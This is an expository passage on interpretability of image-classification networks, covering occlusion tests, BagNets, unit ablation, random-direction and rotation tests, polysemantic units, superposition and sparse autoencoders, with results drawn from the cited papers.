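*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* describes a test that comes closer to showing which parts of an image are sufficient for a correct classification. The researchers took photographs that their scene network classified correctly and divided them into segments. They removed the segment whose loss lowered the correct category's score least, then repeated this until the network misclassified the image. The segments left just before that error are enough for a correct classification, and removing almost any one of them would cause a mistake.

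They did this first with automatically drawn segments and then with a database in which people had outlined and named the objects. The named objects made it possible to count what survived:

| Scene | Objects kept, with the share of simplified images that contained them |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | Bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | Paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | Carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
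| Bookstore | Bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

The network probably relies on beds. Their large size and presence in most bedrooms could make them more likely to survive, but walls are also large and common, and they survived much less often. The low figure for windows is harder to interpret, because many of the photographs may not have had windows.

The order of removal also affects the result. If a bedside lamp and a wardrobe are equally good evidence of a bedroom, the procedure discards whichever has the slightly smaller effect and may then have to keep the other. An object missing from the simplified image could therefore still have influenced the network's answer to the original. Because the procedure uses the category score, it does not identify which units respond to beds. It could be applied to a single unit by stopping when that unit's response falls below, for example, half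 its original value.

### Side effects of covering

Covering a dog's face with a grey square removes the face but adds new edges, which can affect a unit's response. The toy edge kernel, for example, responds with 3 where the image changes from black to white. If a grey square with a brightness of 0.5 covers the white side, the response falls only to 1.5, because the square forms a new edge with the black side. If the same square is placed on an empty black area, its left edge raises the response there from 0 to 1.5.

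Networks trained on photographs have rarely seen images with blocks missing, so their responses to such images can be erratic. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example in which convolutional networks chose a wrong category after a small portion of an image was removed, whichever portion it was. The networks seemed to be responding to the pattern of the mask rather than to what remained visible. This *missingness bias* also affected LIME, a popular method that explains a network's output by removing regions of the image and measuring the effect. The bias made LIME's explanations inconsistent and hard to distinguish from random ones.

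The effect of covering part of an image depends on what covers it. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tested ResNet-50 on images with increasing numbers of 16 × 16 patches covered. Grey patches, set to the average colour of ImageNet, disrupted the network less than black ones, and the shape of the mask may have mattered too. Training on images that already contained grey patches greatly reduced the loss of accuracy, but the paper regards this as only a partial solution. Such training also produces a different network from the one a researcher may want to explain. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) still describes missingness bias as a threat to the reliability of these methods.

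Random noise has the opposite weakness to a plain grey square because, as Fu warns, it may barely disturb a unit driven by fine detail. Prediction difference analysis, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes, fills the covered area with content that is likely given the rest of the image. This keeps the image realistic, but a good model might replace a covered dog's face with another dog's face. A drop in response is most convincing if it occurs with several kinds of cover and does not occur when the same covers are placed elsewhere.

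Covering parts of an image also cannot reveal the effect of something that is not in the image. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit as encoding the *absence* of a concept if adding the concept lowers the unit's response. Such a unit needs only a negative weight on a unit that detects the concept and a positive input from something else. A network could, for example, recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout. The top patches would all show setters, and covering parts of them would not reveal the role of the spaniel's snout.

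Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small hand-built network that detects rightward motion and is inhibited by leftward motion. Neither the top patches nor a standard map of influential pixels revealed the inhibition. It appeared when they calculated pixel influence for images containing leftward motion, and when they searched for inputs that minimized the response. They also note that a label such as "dog and not grass" from a labelled dataset is weaker evidence of inhibition, since it may only mean that the unit's active regions do not overlap with grass. Showing inhibition requires adding grass and seeing the response fall.

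### BagNets

The effect of covering one part of an image usually depends on the other parts. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks without this dependence between distant parts. They replaced most of the 3 × 3 kernels in ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 kernels, which do not widen the receptive field. The three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, have receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide in the last convolutional layer.

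For each patch of that size, the network calculates 2,048 values, and a linear classifier turns these into a score for every category. The score for the whole image is the average of its n patch scores:

score for "tench" = (1/n) × (score of patch 1 + … + score of patch n).

Nothing after this step combines patches, so each patch's contribution to the category score is exact. The positions of the patches also don't affect the score. The name refers to older "bag-of-features" methods, which counted local features in an image regardless of their arrangement.

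BagNet-17 ranked the correct category in its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%, although each of its patches covers only about 2% of a 224-pixel-wide image. BagNets provide exact evidence for each patch but run more slowly, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the feature maps less.

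Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches with the highest score for each category. The network often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for photographs. It recognised book jackets by their lettering and confused them with websites and printed T-shirts. It labelled one photograph "Granny Smith" instead of "cleaver" because the edges of cucumber slices looked like apples.

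These patches are much better evidence than the top patches of an ordinary deep unit. Nothing outside the crop can affect a patch's score, and the score is the patch's actual contribution to the prediction. But someone still has to judge by eye what in the patch matters. A 33-pixel patch passes through many nonlinear layers, and its score does not show whether the fingers, the green water or the boundary between them is responsible.

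In one of several tests of whether ordinary networks work in a similar way, Brendel and Bethge used a texture-synthesis program to scramble photographs, keeping much of the local texture but destroying the overall shapes. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people find many such images hard to recognise. The synthesis program does not work for ResNet or DenseNet, so this result covers only VGG.

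In another test they covered widely spaced patches, about a quarter of the image in total, and compared the effect of covering all the patches together with the sum of the effects of covering each one alone. In a BagNet the two are equal if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16 the two were strongly correlated for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, and the correlation was weaker in deeper, more accurate networks. A high correlation doesn't show that the two are equal, because the correlation would be perfect even if covering the patches together always had half the effect of the sum.

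Finally, they covered the hundred 8 × 8 patches that a BagNet considered most important, about 13% of the image, and tested other networks on the covered images. For comparison, they also covered patches chosen by four standard methods that use the tested network's own gradients or weights. The table gives the probability that the network still assigned to the category it had originally ranked first. Lower values mean that the covered patches mattered more.

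| Network tested | Patches chosen by BagNet-17 | Best of the four standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 |

The BagNet did better than every standard method without access to the tested network, so ordinary networks must rely on many of the same local details. The deeper networks kept more of their original confidence than VGG-16 did. Brendel and Bethge take this as a sign that the deeper networks use larger spatial relationships. Missingness bias complicates both conclusions, because scattered grey squares could affect the networks for reasons unrelated to the content they hide.

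BagNets show that small patches of texture and detail are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but not that other networks use only such patches. A BagNet also gives each patch an exact score, which isn't possible for a unit that combines distant regions. If a unit responds to two wheels joined by a frame, covering the left wheel lowers its response only when the right wheel and the frame are visible, so the left wheel has no fixed score. A BagNet would give a higher bicycle score to five unconnected wheels than to a normal photograph of a bicycle. Even in VGG-16, whose category scores are nearly additive, individual units could combine distant parts in ways that largely average out in the final score.

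### Do selective units matter more?

The second kind of intervention, *ablation*, fixes a unit's output at zero or another constant for every position and every image. Researchers leave the rest of the network unchanged and measure how much worse the network performs.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether ablating a unit does more damage if the unit responds selectively to one category. They measured selectivity with the index that Gale and colleagues later criticised. They ran the tests on a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

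Removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. There was no sign in the ImageNet network that selective units were more important either. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or the inputs that excite them most, may be misleading.

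They also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise their examples, lost even more. A network that does well on new images therefore seems to depend relatively little on any one unit, which makes it harder to measure what a single unit does.

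Fixing units at their average output did more damage than fixing them at zero, possibly because a ReLU often outputs zero, so later layers received that value many times during training. Morcos and colleagues add that they measured selectivity for categories, not for features. A unit that responds only to fur would score low on their index if fur appears in a hundred categories, and their results don't show how much such a unit matters.

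### Damage to individual categories

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment of removing individual units and measured accuracy for each category separately. One conv5 unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, in line with the earlier results, but lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50%.

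This kind of damage barely shows in an average over all categories. If accuracy for one of 365 categories falls by 50 percentage points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points. Removing a unit caused a drop above 10% in at least one category for more than half of the conv5 units. Here too, a unit's selectivity predicted the overall loss poorly, but it predicted the largest loss in any one category fairly well.

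With 365 categories, the worst-affected one would show some drop in accuracy by chance, even if the removed unit had no special role in recognizing it. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared units with random weighted combinations of all the units in the layer. Removing one of these combinations lowered accuracy on its worst-affected category less than removing a single unit usually did, so chance does not explain the result.

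In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same scene categories. They first labelled the layer's 512 units with Network Dissection. Then, for each category, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone reduced the network's accuracy at telling that category from all the others, a two-way test on which chance is 50%.

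| Units removed | Ski resort against all other scenes | All 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The top twenty units together were necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient for distinguishing them from other scenes. The pattern held across the 365 categories. Removing the top twenty units for a category left an average accuracy of 53.0%, and keeping only those twenty lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6%. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the changes in accuracy on other images, so the ranking did not simply fit quirks of the test images.

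They also altered photographs imperceptibly to make the network misclassify them. When the network misclassified a ski resort as a bedroom, the responses of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and units for beds, heads and sofas responded where there were none. Across 1,000 such images, the units that changed most were the ones they had identified by ablation as important for the original or the new category.

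The two groups' conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because the groups asked different questions. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity does not predict how much removing it damages the network as a whole. Bau and colleagues looked for the units that a particular category depends on, and found a small group whose labels make sense for that category. They chose these units by the damage that removing them caused and then looked at their labels, so the result does not mean that every unit with a clear label is important. They also report that units important to many categories tended to match their labels better.

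Ablation also cannot confirm that a unit's label is correct. Removing the "snow" unit shows that the network relies on its output to recognise ski resorts, but the damage would be the same if the unit actually responded to any large white area. To establish that the network uses the unit as a sign of snow, researchers must show both that changing the snow in an image changes the unit's response and that changing this response changes the prediction.

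### When other units carry the same information

Suppose two units both respond to snow, each adds 4 to the ski resort score, and the best competing category scores 3. Removing either unit leaves a score of 4, so the network still answers correctly, but if both are removed the score falls to 0 and it answers incorrectly. A test that removes one unit at a time therefore makes each look unimportant, just as each part of the dog looked irrelevant to the fur unit.

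Such redundancy may help explain why Morcos and colleagues found that selective units seemed to matter so little. It also affects the rankings that Bau and colleagues used, since a unit with a close substitute would rank low even if the network used it constantly. The twenty units ranked most important for a category are therefore not necessarily all the units that contribute to it. But any substitutes among the other 492 were evidently not enough on their own, because removing the top twenty reduced accuracy almost to chance.

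Training with dropout, which switches off random units, can increase redundancy. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can compensate by copying information to several units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half of the units in AlexNet's conv5, removing any one of them afterwards harmed the classification of individual categories much less. Fewer conv5 units had clear labels, and removing conv4 units did more harm. A unit's importance depends partly on how the network was trained, even if the task stays the same.

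Removing several units together is a partial solution. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given category. Removing five units lowered a category's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units made a negligible difference. This procedure can still miss a pair of units that substitute perfectly for each other, because removing either one first has no effect.

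*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes the same problem in a language model, where removing one readable unit changed the prediction error by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to the many other units that carried the same feature, and recommends removing the feature from all of them at once.

Researchers can also choose units by their effect on the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, calculated how much each unit in ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the network's top category for 50,000 photographs. A very active unit can lower that score, so a unit's activity alone does not show whether it raises or lowers the score. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of units that tended to contribute together.

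Removing the 2% of units with the largest weights in the two groups most relevant to the category "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy for that category and left others largely unaffected. Keeping only selected units produced a network that could recognise almost nothing but black widows. Melander and colleagues identified necessary and sufficient units more reliably using groups based on contributions than groups based on activity, so they needed to remove fewer units to eliminate a category.

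The location of a unit's preferred content can also help predict its importance. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructed an image from each unit's activity for one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the units by how much of the reconstruction lay on the tail. Units with a larger share on the tail had more influence on the network's predictions, and the ranking also worked for other Birman cats.

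### Turning a feature up and down

Accuracy is a crude measure of what a unit represents. If removing a unit makes the network fail to recognize ski resorts, the unit could have represented snow, whiteness or steep slopes. These are easier to tell apart if changing the unit visibly changes an image.

In networks that generate images, the effect of removing units can be seen directly in the pictures. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network, in this case a convolutional network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures of churches. They chose the 20 units in one layer whose activity best matched the location of trees. Setting these units to zero reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and the network filled in walls and windows where the trees had been.

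Switching on 20 "door" units at a chosen position on a building usually added a door whose size and style suited its surroundings, but doing so on a tree or in the sky almost never added one. The effect of these units therefore depends on what other units represent at the same place, so "door" only partly describes what these 20 units do.

A classifier does not produce pictures, so its units need a separate decoder. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) used one to interpret features of two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activity and then changed one feature at a time. If a feature has the value z at some position and adds z times a pattern w to the network's activity there, scaling it by γ changes the activity from h to

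h + (γ − 1) · z · w.

Gu and colleagues multiplied a feature's activity by a factor γ, where 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. They changed only the positions that accounted for most of the feature's activity, which limited side effects elsewhere. A decoder trained to turn the network's activity back into images then produced a picture for each value of γ.

In one example, the images that most strongly activated a feature all showed birds with pale tail feathers. The feature could have been responding to several things, including the tail's pose, its prominence and whether the bird was flying. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which favours colour as the explanation.

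Gu and colleagues tested whether such pictures help in general by giving a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature, then asking it which of two similar new photographs activated the feature more. The table shows the language model's accuracy on DINOv3 features, where guessing would give 50%.

| Evidence | North American birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
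| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activity images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Top images, low-activity images and reconstructions | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Across both networks and all four datasets, adding reconstructions to the top and low-activity images improved accuracy in seven of eight cases and by about one percentage point on average over all eight. Adding low-activity images to the top images had a larger effect, about five points on average. Reconstructions thus provide some information that the photographs do not, but images that do not activate a feature are easier to obtain and more effective to add to the top patches. The benefit was clearest for birds and cars, where the photographs resemble each other and small differences matter.

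The reconstructions also depend on what the decoder has learned about how images usually look. When Gu and colleagues fed the altered pictures back into the network, the features they had changed moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The figure was 87.0% for features that summarise the whole image, which they changed through combinations of local features. A visible change in a reconstruction is therefore a good reason to test an explanation on new photographs, but not enough to confirm it. Gu and colleagues also tested the method only on sparse-autoencoder features in vision transformers, so it may work less well for individual convolutional units, which often respond to several unrelated things.

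## Single units and combinations of units

The methods described so far interpret one unit at a time, on the assumption that a network stores its features in single units. It could also store them in combinations of units. A *direction* is a weighted combination of the units in one layer. If two units output 3 and 1 at some position and a direction has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 for them, the direction's value there is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. A single unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0, so researchers can find top images for any direction in the same way as for a unit.

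### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the top images for single units with those for random directions. In a network for handwritten digits, one unit's top images shared a rounded lower stroke and another's shared a diagonal stroke. The top images for random directions had just as much in common, such as a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with ImageNet photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the layer's activity as a whole, not in individual units.

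"Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives fairly informal evidence that random combinations of units are about as interpretable as single units. The top images for each were judged by eye, and the paper prints a few rows per condition without counts. Some of its descriptions join two features with "or", such as "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". The paper acknowledges that top images do not explain how a unit or combination behaves on other inputs.

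Random directions could have coherent top images because photographs of similar things cause similar activity in a late layer, and therefore have similar values along any direction. If photographs of school buses happen to have slightly higher values along a random direction than other images do, the 50 in ImageNet's validation set can fill all of that direction's top nine places.

Coherent top patches alone do not show that a unit differs from a random direction in the same layer. If a unit's top nine patches all show dogs, this is evidence that the network uses the unit for dogs only if random directions rarely produce top patches as coherent.

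### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection, their automatic labelling method, to compare single units with combinations of units. They counted the labels for a layer's units, then replaced the units with random mixtures of them and counted again.

Suppose one unit responds to snow and another to trees. Rotating their outputs by 45 degrees gives two new values, (snow + trees)/√2 and (trees − snow)/√2. For snow alone, the original outputs of 1 and 0 become 0.71 and −0.71. For trees alone, both new values are 0.71. The first new value is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish snow from trees. The two values together still contain all the original information, which the next layer could recover by reversing the rotation.

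Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Each new value was a mixture of all 256 units, with a typical weight of about 1/16. Network Dissection found 80% fewer concepts after the rotation, whereas it should have found about as many as before if random directions were as interpretable as units. The number of concepts fell steadily as the rotation increased. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports a large drop in both networks tested.

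The Network Dissection result is good evidence against the idea that all directions are equally meaningful. The two studies are still compatible, because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few images that produced the strongest responses, while Network Dissection compares the top 0.5% of responses with outlines of named concepts. A random direction could easily seem meaningful in a few images without matching any of those concepts.

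The rotation test has some limits:

- It misses directions that respond to patterns without a label in the dataset.
- It counts distinct concepts. If ten directions all detect sky, they add one concept, so a drop of 80% does not mean that 80% fewer directions are interpretable.
- It compares units with random directions, not with the best ones. If a network's features lay at a slight angle to its units, a random rotation would still destroy most of the detectors, even though the units were not the best directions to study.

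### One thing in several guises, or several things

A unit's top patches can be mixed for two reasons. The unit may be *multifaceted*, responding to one thing that can look very different from image to image, or *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things.

Output units are the clearest examples of multifaceted units. The unit for "grocery store" must respond to rows of fruit, a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) developed a way to make a separate synthetic image for each facet. For an output unit in a version of AlexNet, they sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its category into ten clusters by the activity the photographs caused in a late layer. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, then optimised an image starting from that blurry average instead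 of random noise. For the "bell pepper" unit, this produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers.

Nguyen and colleagues did the same for hidden units, using the 1,000 validation photographs (or patches of them) that activated each unit most strongly. Units in conv1 and conv2 had no noticeable facets. From conv3 onwards the facets differed, at first in rotation, pose and colour, and in deeper layers in the number and kind of objects. The published examples were chosen by hand, so they show that multifaceted units exist at many depths but not how common such units are.

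*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a polysemantic unit in InceptionV1, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images for the unit show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and the paper argues from this that the unit does not detect some subtle feature common to all three. Such units make weights harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

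It is not always possible to tell from patches alone whether a unit is multifaceted or polysemantic. Nguyen and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer whose top 15 images included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. The unit could detect "something underwater" or be a mixture of several detectors. They tried two methods that trace a response back to the pixels, but neither settled the question. Clustering the images could not settle it either, because the researchers choose the number of clusters in advance.

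*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, a ResNet-50 unit whose top patches show toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups. Dreyer and colleagues think the unit responds to triangular shapes, which both contain. Someone who relied on the objects' names would call this unit polysemantic, probably wrongly.

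A viewer can also miss a real connection between images. Apples and a shopfront look nothing alike, and only the unit's known category shows that they belong together. Hidden units have no known category, so interpretations of them have to be tested with new images. A strong response to plain paper triangles would support Dreyer and colleagues' interpretation of the windmill unit, and a strong response to empty blue water would support the interpretation "something underwater".

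### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies superposition as a possible reason for polysemantic units. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction, and these directions overlap.

An invented layer with two units can represent three features: cat faces, lettering and car fronts. Unit 1 responds to cat faces and car fronts, and unit 2 responds to lettering and car fronts. Three units in the next layer recover the features as follows:

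- cat face = ReLU(unit 1 − unit 2)
- lettering = ReLU(unit 2 − unit 1)
- car front = ReLU(unit 1 + unit 2 − 1)

| Content at the position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat face | Lettering | Car front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lettering | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat face and lettering | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are correct. In the last row, a cat face next to some lettering produces the same two outputs as a car front, so the next layer detects a car that isn't there.

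How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each one appears independently at 1% of positions. A cat face and lettering then appear together without a car front at about one position in 10,000, while at least one of the three features is present at about 3% of positions. The network can therefore represent a third feature while rarely making a mistake. If each feature appeared at half of all positions, the same mistake would occur at one position in eight, and the network would probably do better to represent only two features with its two units.

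Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, and at 90%, it represented all five.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with the number of units. In a layer of 256 units, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 1/16, so they barely overlap. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

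Polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. The rotated layer that mixed snow and trees had two units, enough for its two features, but each unit responded to both features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also distinguishes the two ideas.

Replacing units with directions does not remove all ambiguity. The car-front direction in the example gives equal weight to both units, and a cat face has a value of 0.71 along it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes more generally that if a layer has more features than dimensions, some feature directions must themselves be polysemantic. The network needs a nonlinear step to remove the overlap. In the example, this step is the −1 followed by a ReLU.

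### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

If a layer has more features than units, researchers need to find more directions than there are units. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to rewrite the layer's activity x at one position as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f is the strength of that feature, which is zero or positive. Training reduces the difference between the two sides and also penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once.

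In the two-unit example, the outputs (1, 1) could come from one car front or from a cat face plus lettering. The penalty is the sum of each feature's strength times the length of its direction. It is √2 (about 1.41) for the car front and 2 for the cat face and lettering together, so the autoencoder represents the outputs as a car front. This is usually right, but when a cat face does appear beside lettering, the autoencoder makes the same mistake as the network.

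In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as its layer had units. Gorton trained them on ten positions from each ImageNet training photograph, sampling positions with strong activity more often because most positions produce little.

The main test used the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues had described these units as jointly covering all orientations, but Gorton found several orientations to which no unit responded. Gorton tested the autoencoder's features on synthetic curves of various orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known units, and others responded to the missing orientations. The network had apparently spread the detectors for those orientations over several units, so anyone who studied the units one by one would have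 missed them.

The autoencoder also separated some mixed units. One unit responded to boundaries but preferred those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder found one feature for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries. A second unit, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into a feature for each orientation and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. The third feature became weaker and the other two stronger.

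This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. A heavier penalty can change which set of features is optimal, even when the network stays the same.

Gorton at first assumed that each feature would stay within one of InceptionV1's parallel convolutional branches, and trained autoencoders on only one branch of each of the two deepest layers. But in a later autoencoder trained on all branches of the curve detectors' layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights on the 5 × 5 branch, and many features seemed to be spread across branches. The features from the first experiment remain valid, but the experiment probably missed others. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives further examples of features spread across branches and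 notes that understanding the network on a larger scale needs more work.

Features found by an autoencoder still have to be labeled, and top patches are as limited a guide to features as they are to units. Gorton reduced the problem by sampling photographs from ten bands of activation between zero and each feature's maximum. Tests with the synthetic curves provide stronger evidence than any set of patches, but most features have no such test. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without systematically counting how many features are interpretable.

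### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Instead of learning new directions for a whole layer, one can try to split each mixed unit into its parts. If cat faces and car fronts excite the same unit, they probably do so through different units in the layer below. Dreyer and colleagues used this idea in PURE:

1. Find the 100 ImageNet images that excite a unit most.
2. For each image, estimate how much every unit in the layer below contributed to the response, by multiplying its output by the derivative of the response with respect to that output.
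3. Sort the images into two clusters with similar contributions, and treat each cluster as a "virtual" unit.
4. Assign any new image to the cluster whose contributions it matches best.

PURE split the images that excite one unit in the last layer before ResNet-50's classifier into printed letters and orcas, and those that excite another into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. The researchers used CLIP to measure how alike the cropped images in each cluster were. PURE separated the images better than clustering by the activity of the unit's whole layer. The whole layer responds to everything in the photograph, so two images that excite the unit for the same reason can produce different layer activity if one also contains a boat.

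Dreyer and colleagues estimate that a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 units are clearly polysemantic and that most are not. They considered only the 100 images that activate each unit most strongly. La Rosa and colleagues found unrelated labels in about 85% of units, but this does not conflict with the estimate because they included weaker responses and studied a different network.

A unit that draws on different lower units for different images may still detect a single feature. The unit that computed |a − b| received its value from one lower unit for bright-to-dark edges and from another for dark-to-bright edges. PURE would split it into two, although "an edge of either polarity" describes it well. It might also split a detector for bell peppers into red and green ones. Using two clusters for every unit adds to this problem, because some units have three themes and others only one.

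Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, developed a method that chooses the number of clusters from the data and builds actual subunits. It divides the original unit's incoming weights among them. If an input contributes clearly more to one cluster, the matching subunit gets the whole weight. If several clusters clearly stand out, their subunits share it, and if none does, all subunits get an equal share. An invented unit for cats and cars might split like this:

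| Lower unit | Original weight | Cat subunit | Car subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Headlights | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Smooth curves | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the units for whiskers and smooth curves each output 1 and the unit for headlights outputs 0, the subunits give 2.5 and 0.5. Their sum is 3, which is the original unit's value before its nonlinear step. The sum matches the original value for every image, so the network's predictions do not change. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, only approximates the original activity.

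Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on vision transformers. Their one convolutional network was ConvNeXtV2-Base, and the results there were mixed. The *C-Score* measures how similar a unit's 100 strongest images are in the network's own representation. *SIM@1* measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's responses across all the test images, including weak ones. Both use a scale on which 100 is best. The table compares DUNE with two kinds of sparse autoencoder:

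| ConvNeXtV2-Base | C-Score | SIM@1 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 9.9 | 18.2 | 86.74% |
| DUNE subunits | 32.7 | 18.5 | 86.74% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 30.4 | 33.0 | 86.69% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 25.7 | 29.8 | 86.70% |

DUNE more than tripled the similarity of the strongest images but barely improved the prediction of responses in general. The subunits were much easier to interpret than the original units only in their strongest responses, so looking at the strongest images alone would overstate the improvement. Three vision-language models compared units by their nine strongest images and ranked DUNE fourth of the six options in this network, behind three of the four autoencoders.

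One possible reason is that DUNE's subunits, unlike an autoencoder's features, are active almost everywhere and can be negative. Bağcı and colleagues expected weak activity to lower SIM@1, but it did not seem to on DINOv2, a vision transformer. DUNE raised SIM@1 there from 10.5 to 34.1, the best result of any method they compared, and the C-Score from 36.2 to 64.9.

They also ran a control much like the random directions of Szegedy and colleagues, splitting DINOv2's units into random groups of weights. This gave a C-Score of 35.7 and a SIM@1 of 13.4, so DUNE's gains on this network do not come simply from having more units. Another variant reached a C-Score of 80.1, well above DUNE's, but a SIM@1 of only 25.7, so units with more coherent top images are not always better described by a single concept.

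DUNE currently works only for linear layers and 1 × 1 convolutions, which excludes most layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. It also splits each unit separately, so several units can yield subunits for the same concept.

### Why single units still matter

A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives single units a role that other directions do not have. Suppose a layer's weights produce the values 1 and −1 in two units for one feature, and 1 and 0 for another. The ReLU turns both pairs into 1 and 0, so later layers cannot distinguish the two features. A feature with its own unit avoids this interference.

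Elhage and colleagues call this a *privileged basis*, meaning that the layer's design encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee it. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, have no such function. As in a linear network, any reversible mixture of these numbers would work equally well, so there is no reason to expect a single number to have its own meaning.

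Ablation experiments also support studying single units, since removing a unit usually lowers accuracy on particular categories more than removing a random direction does. But Zhou and colleagues found only a small difference in overall accuracy.

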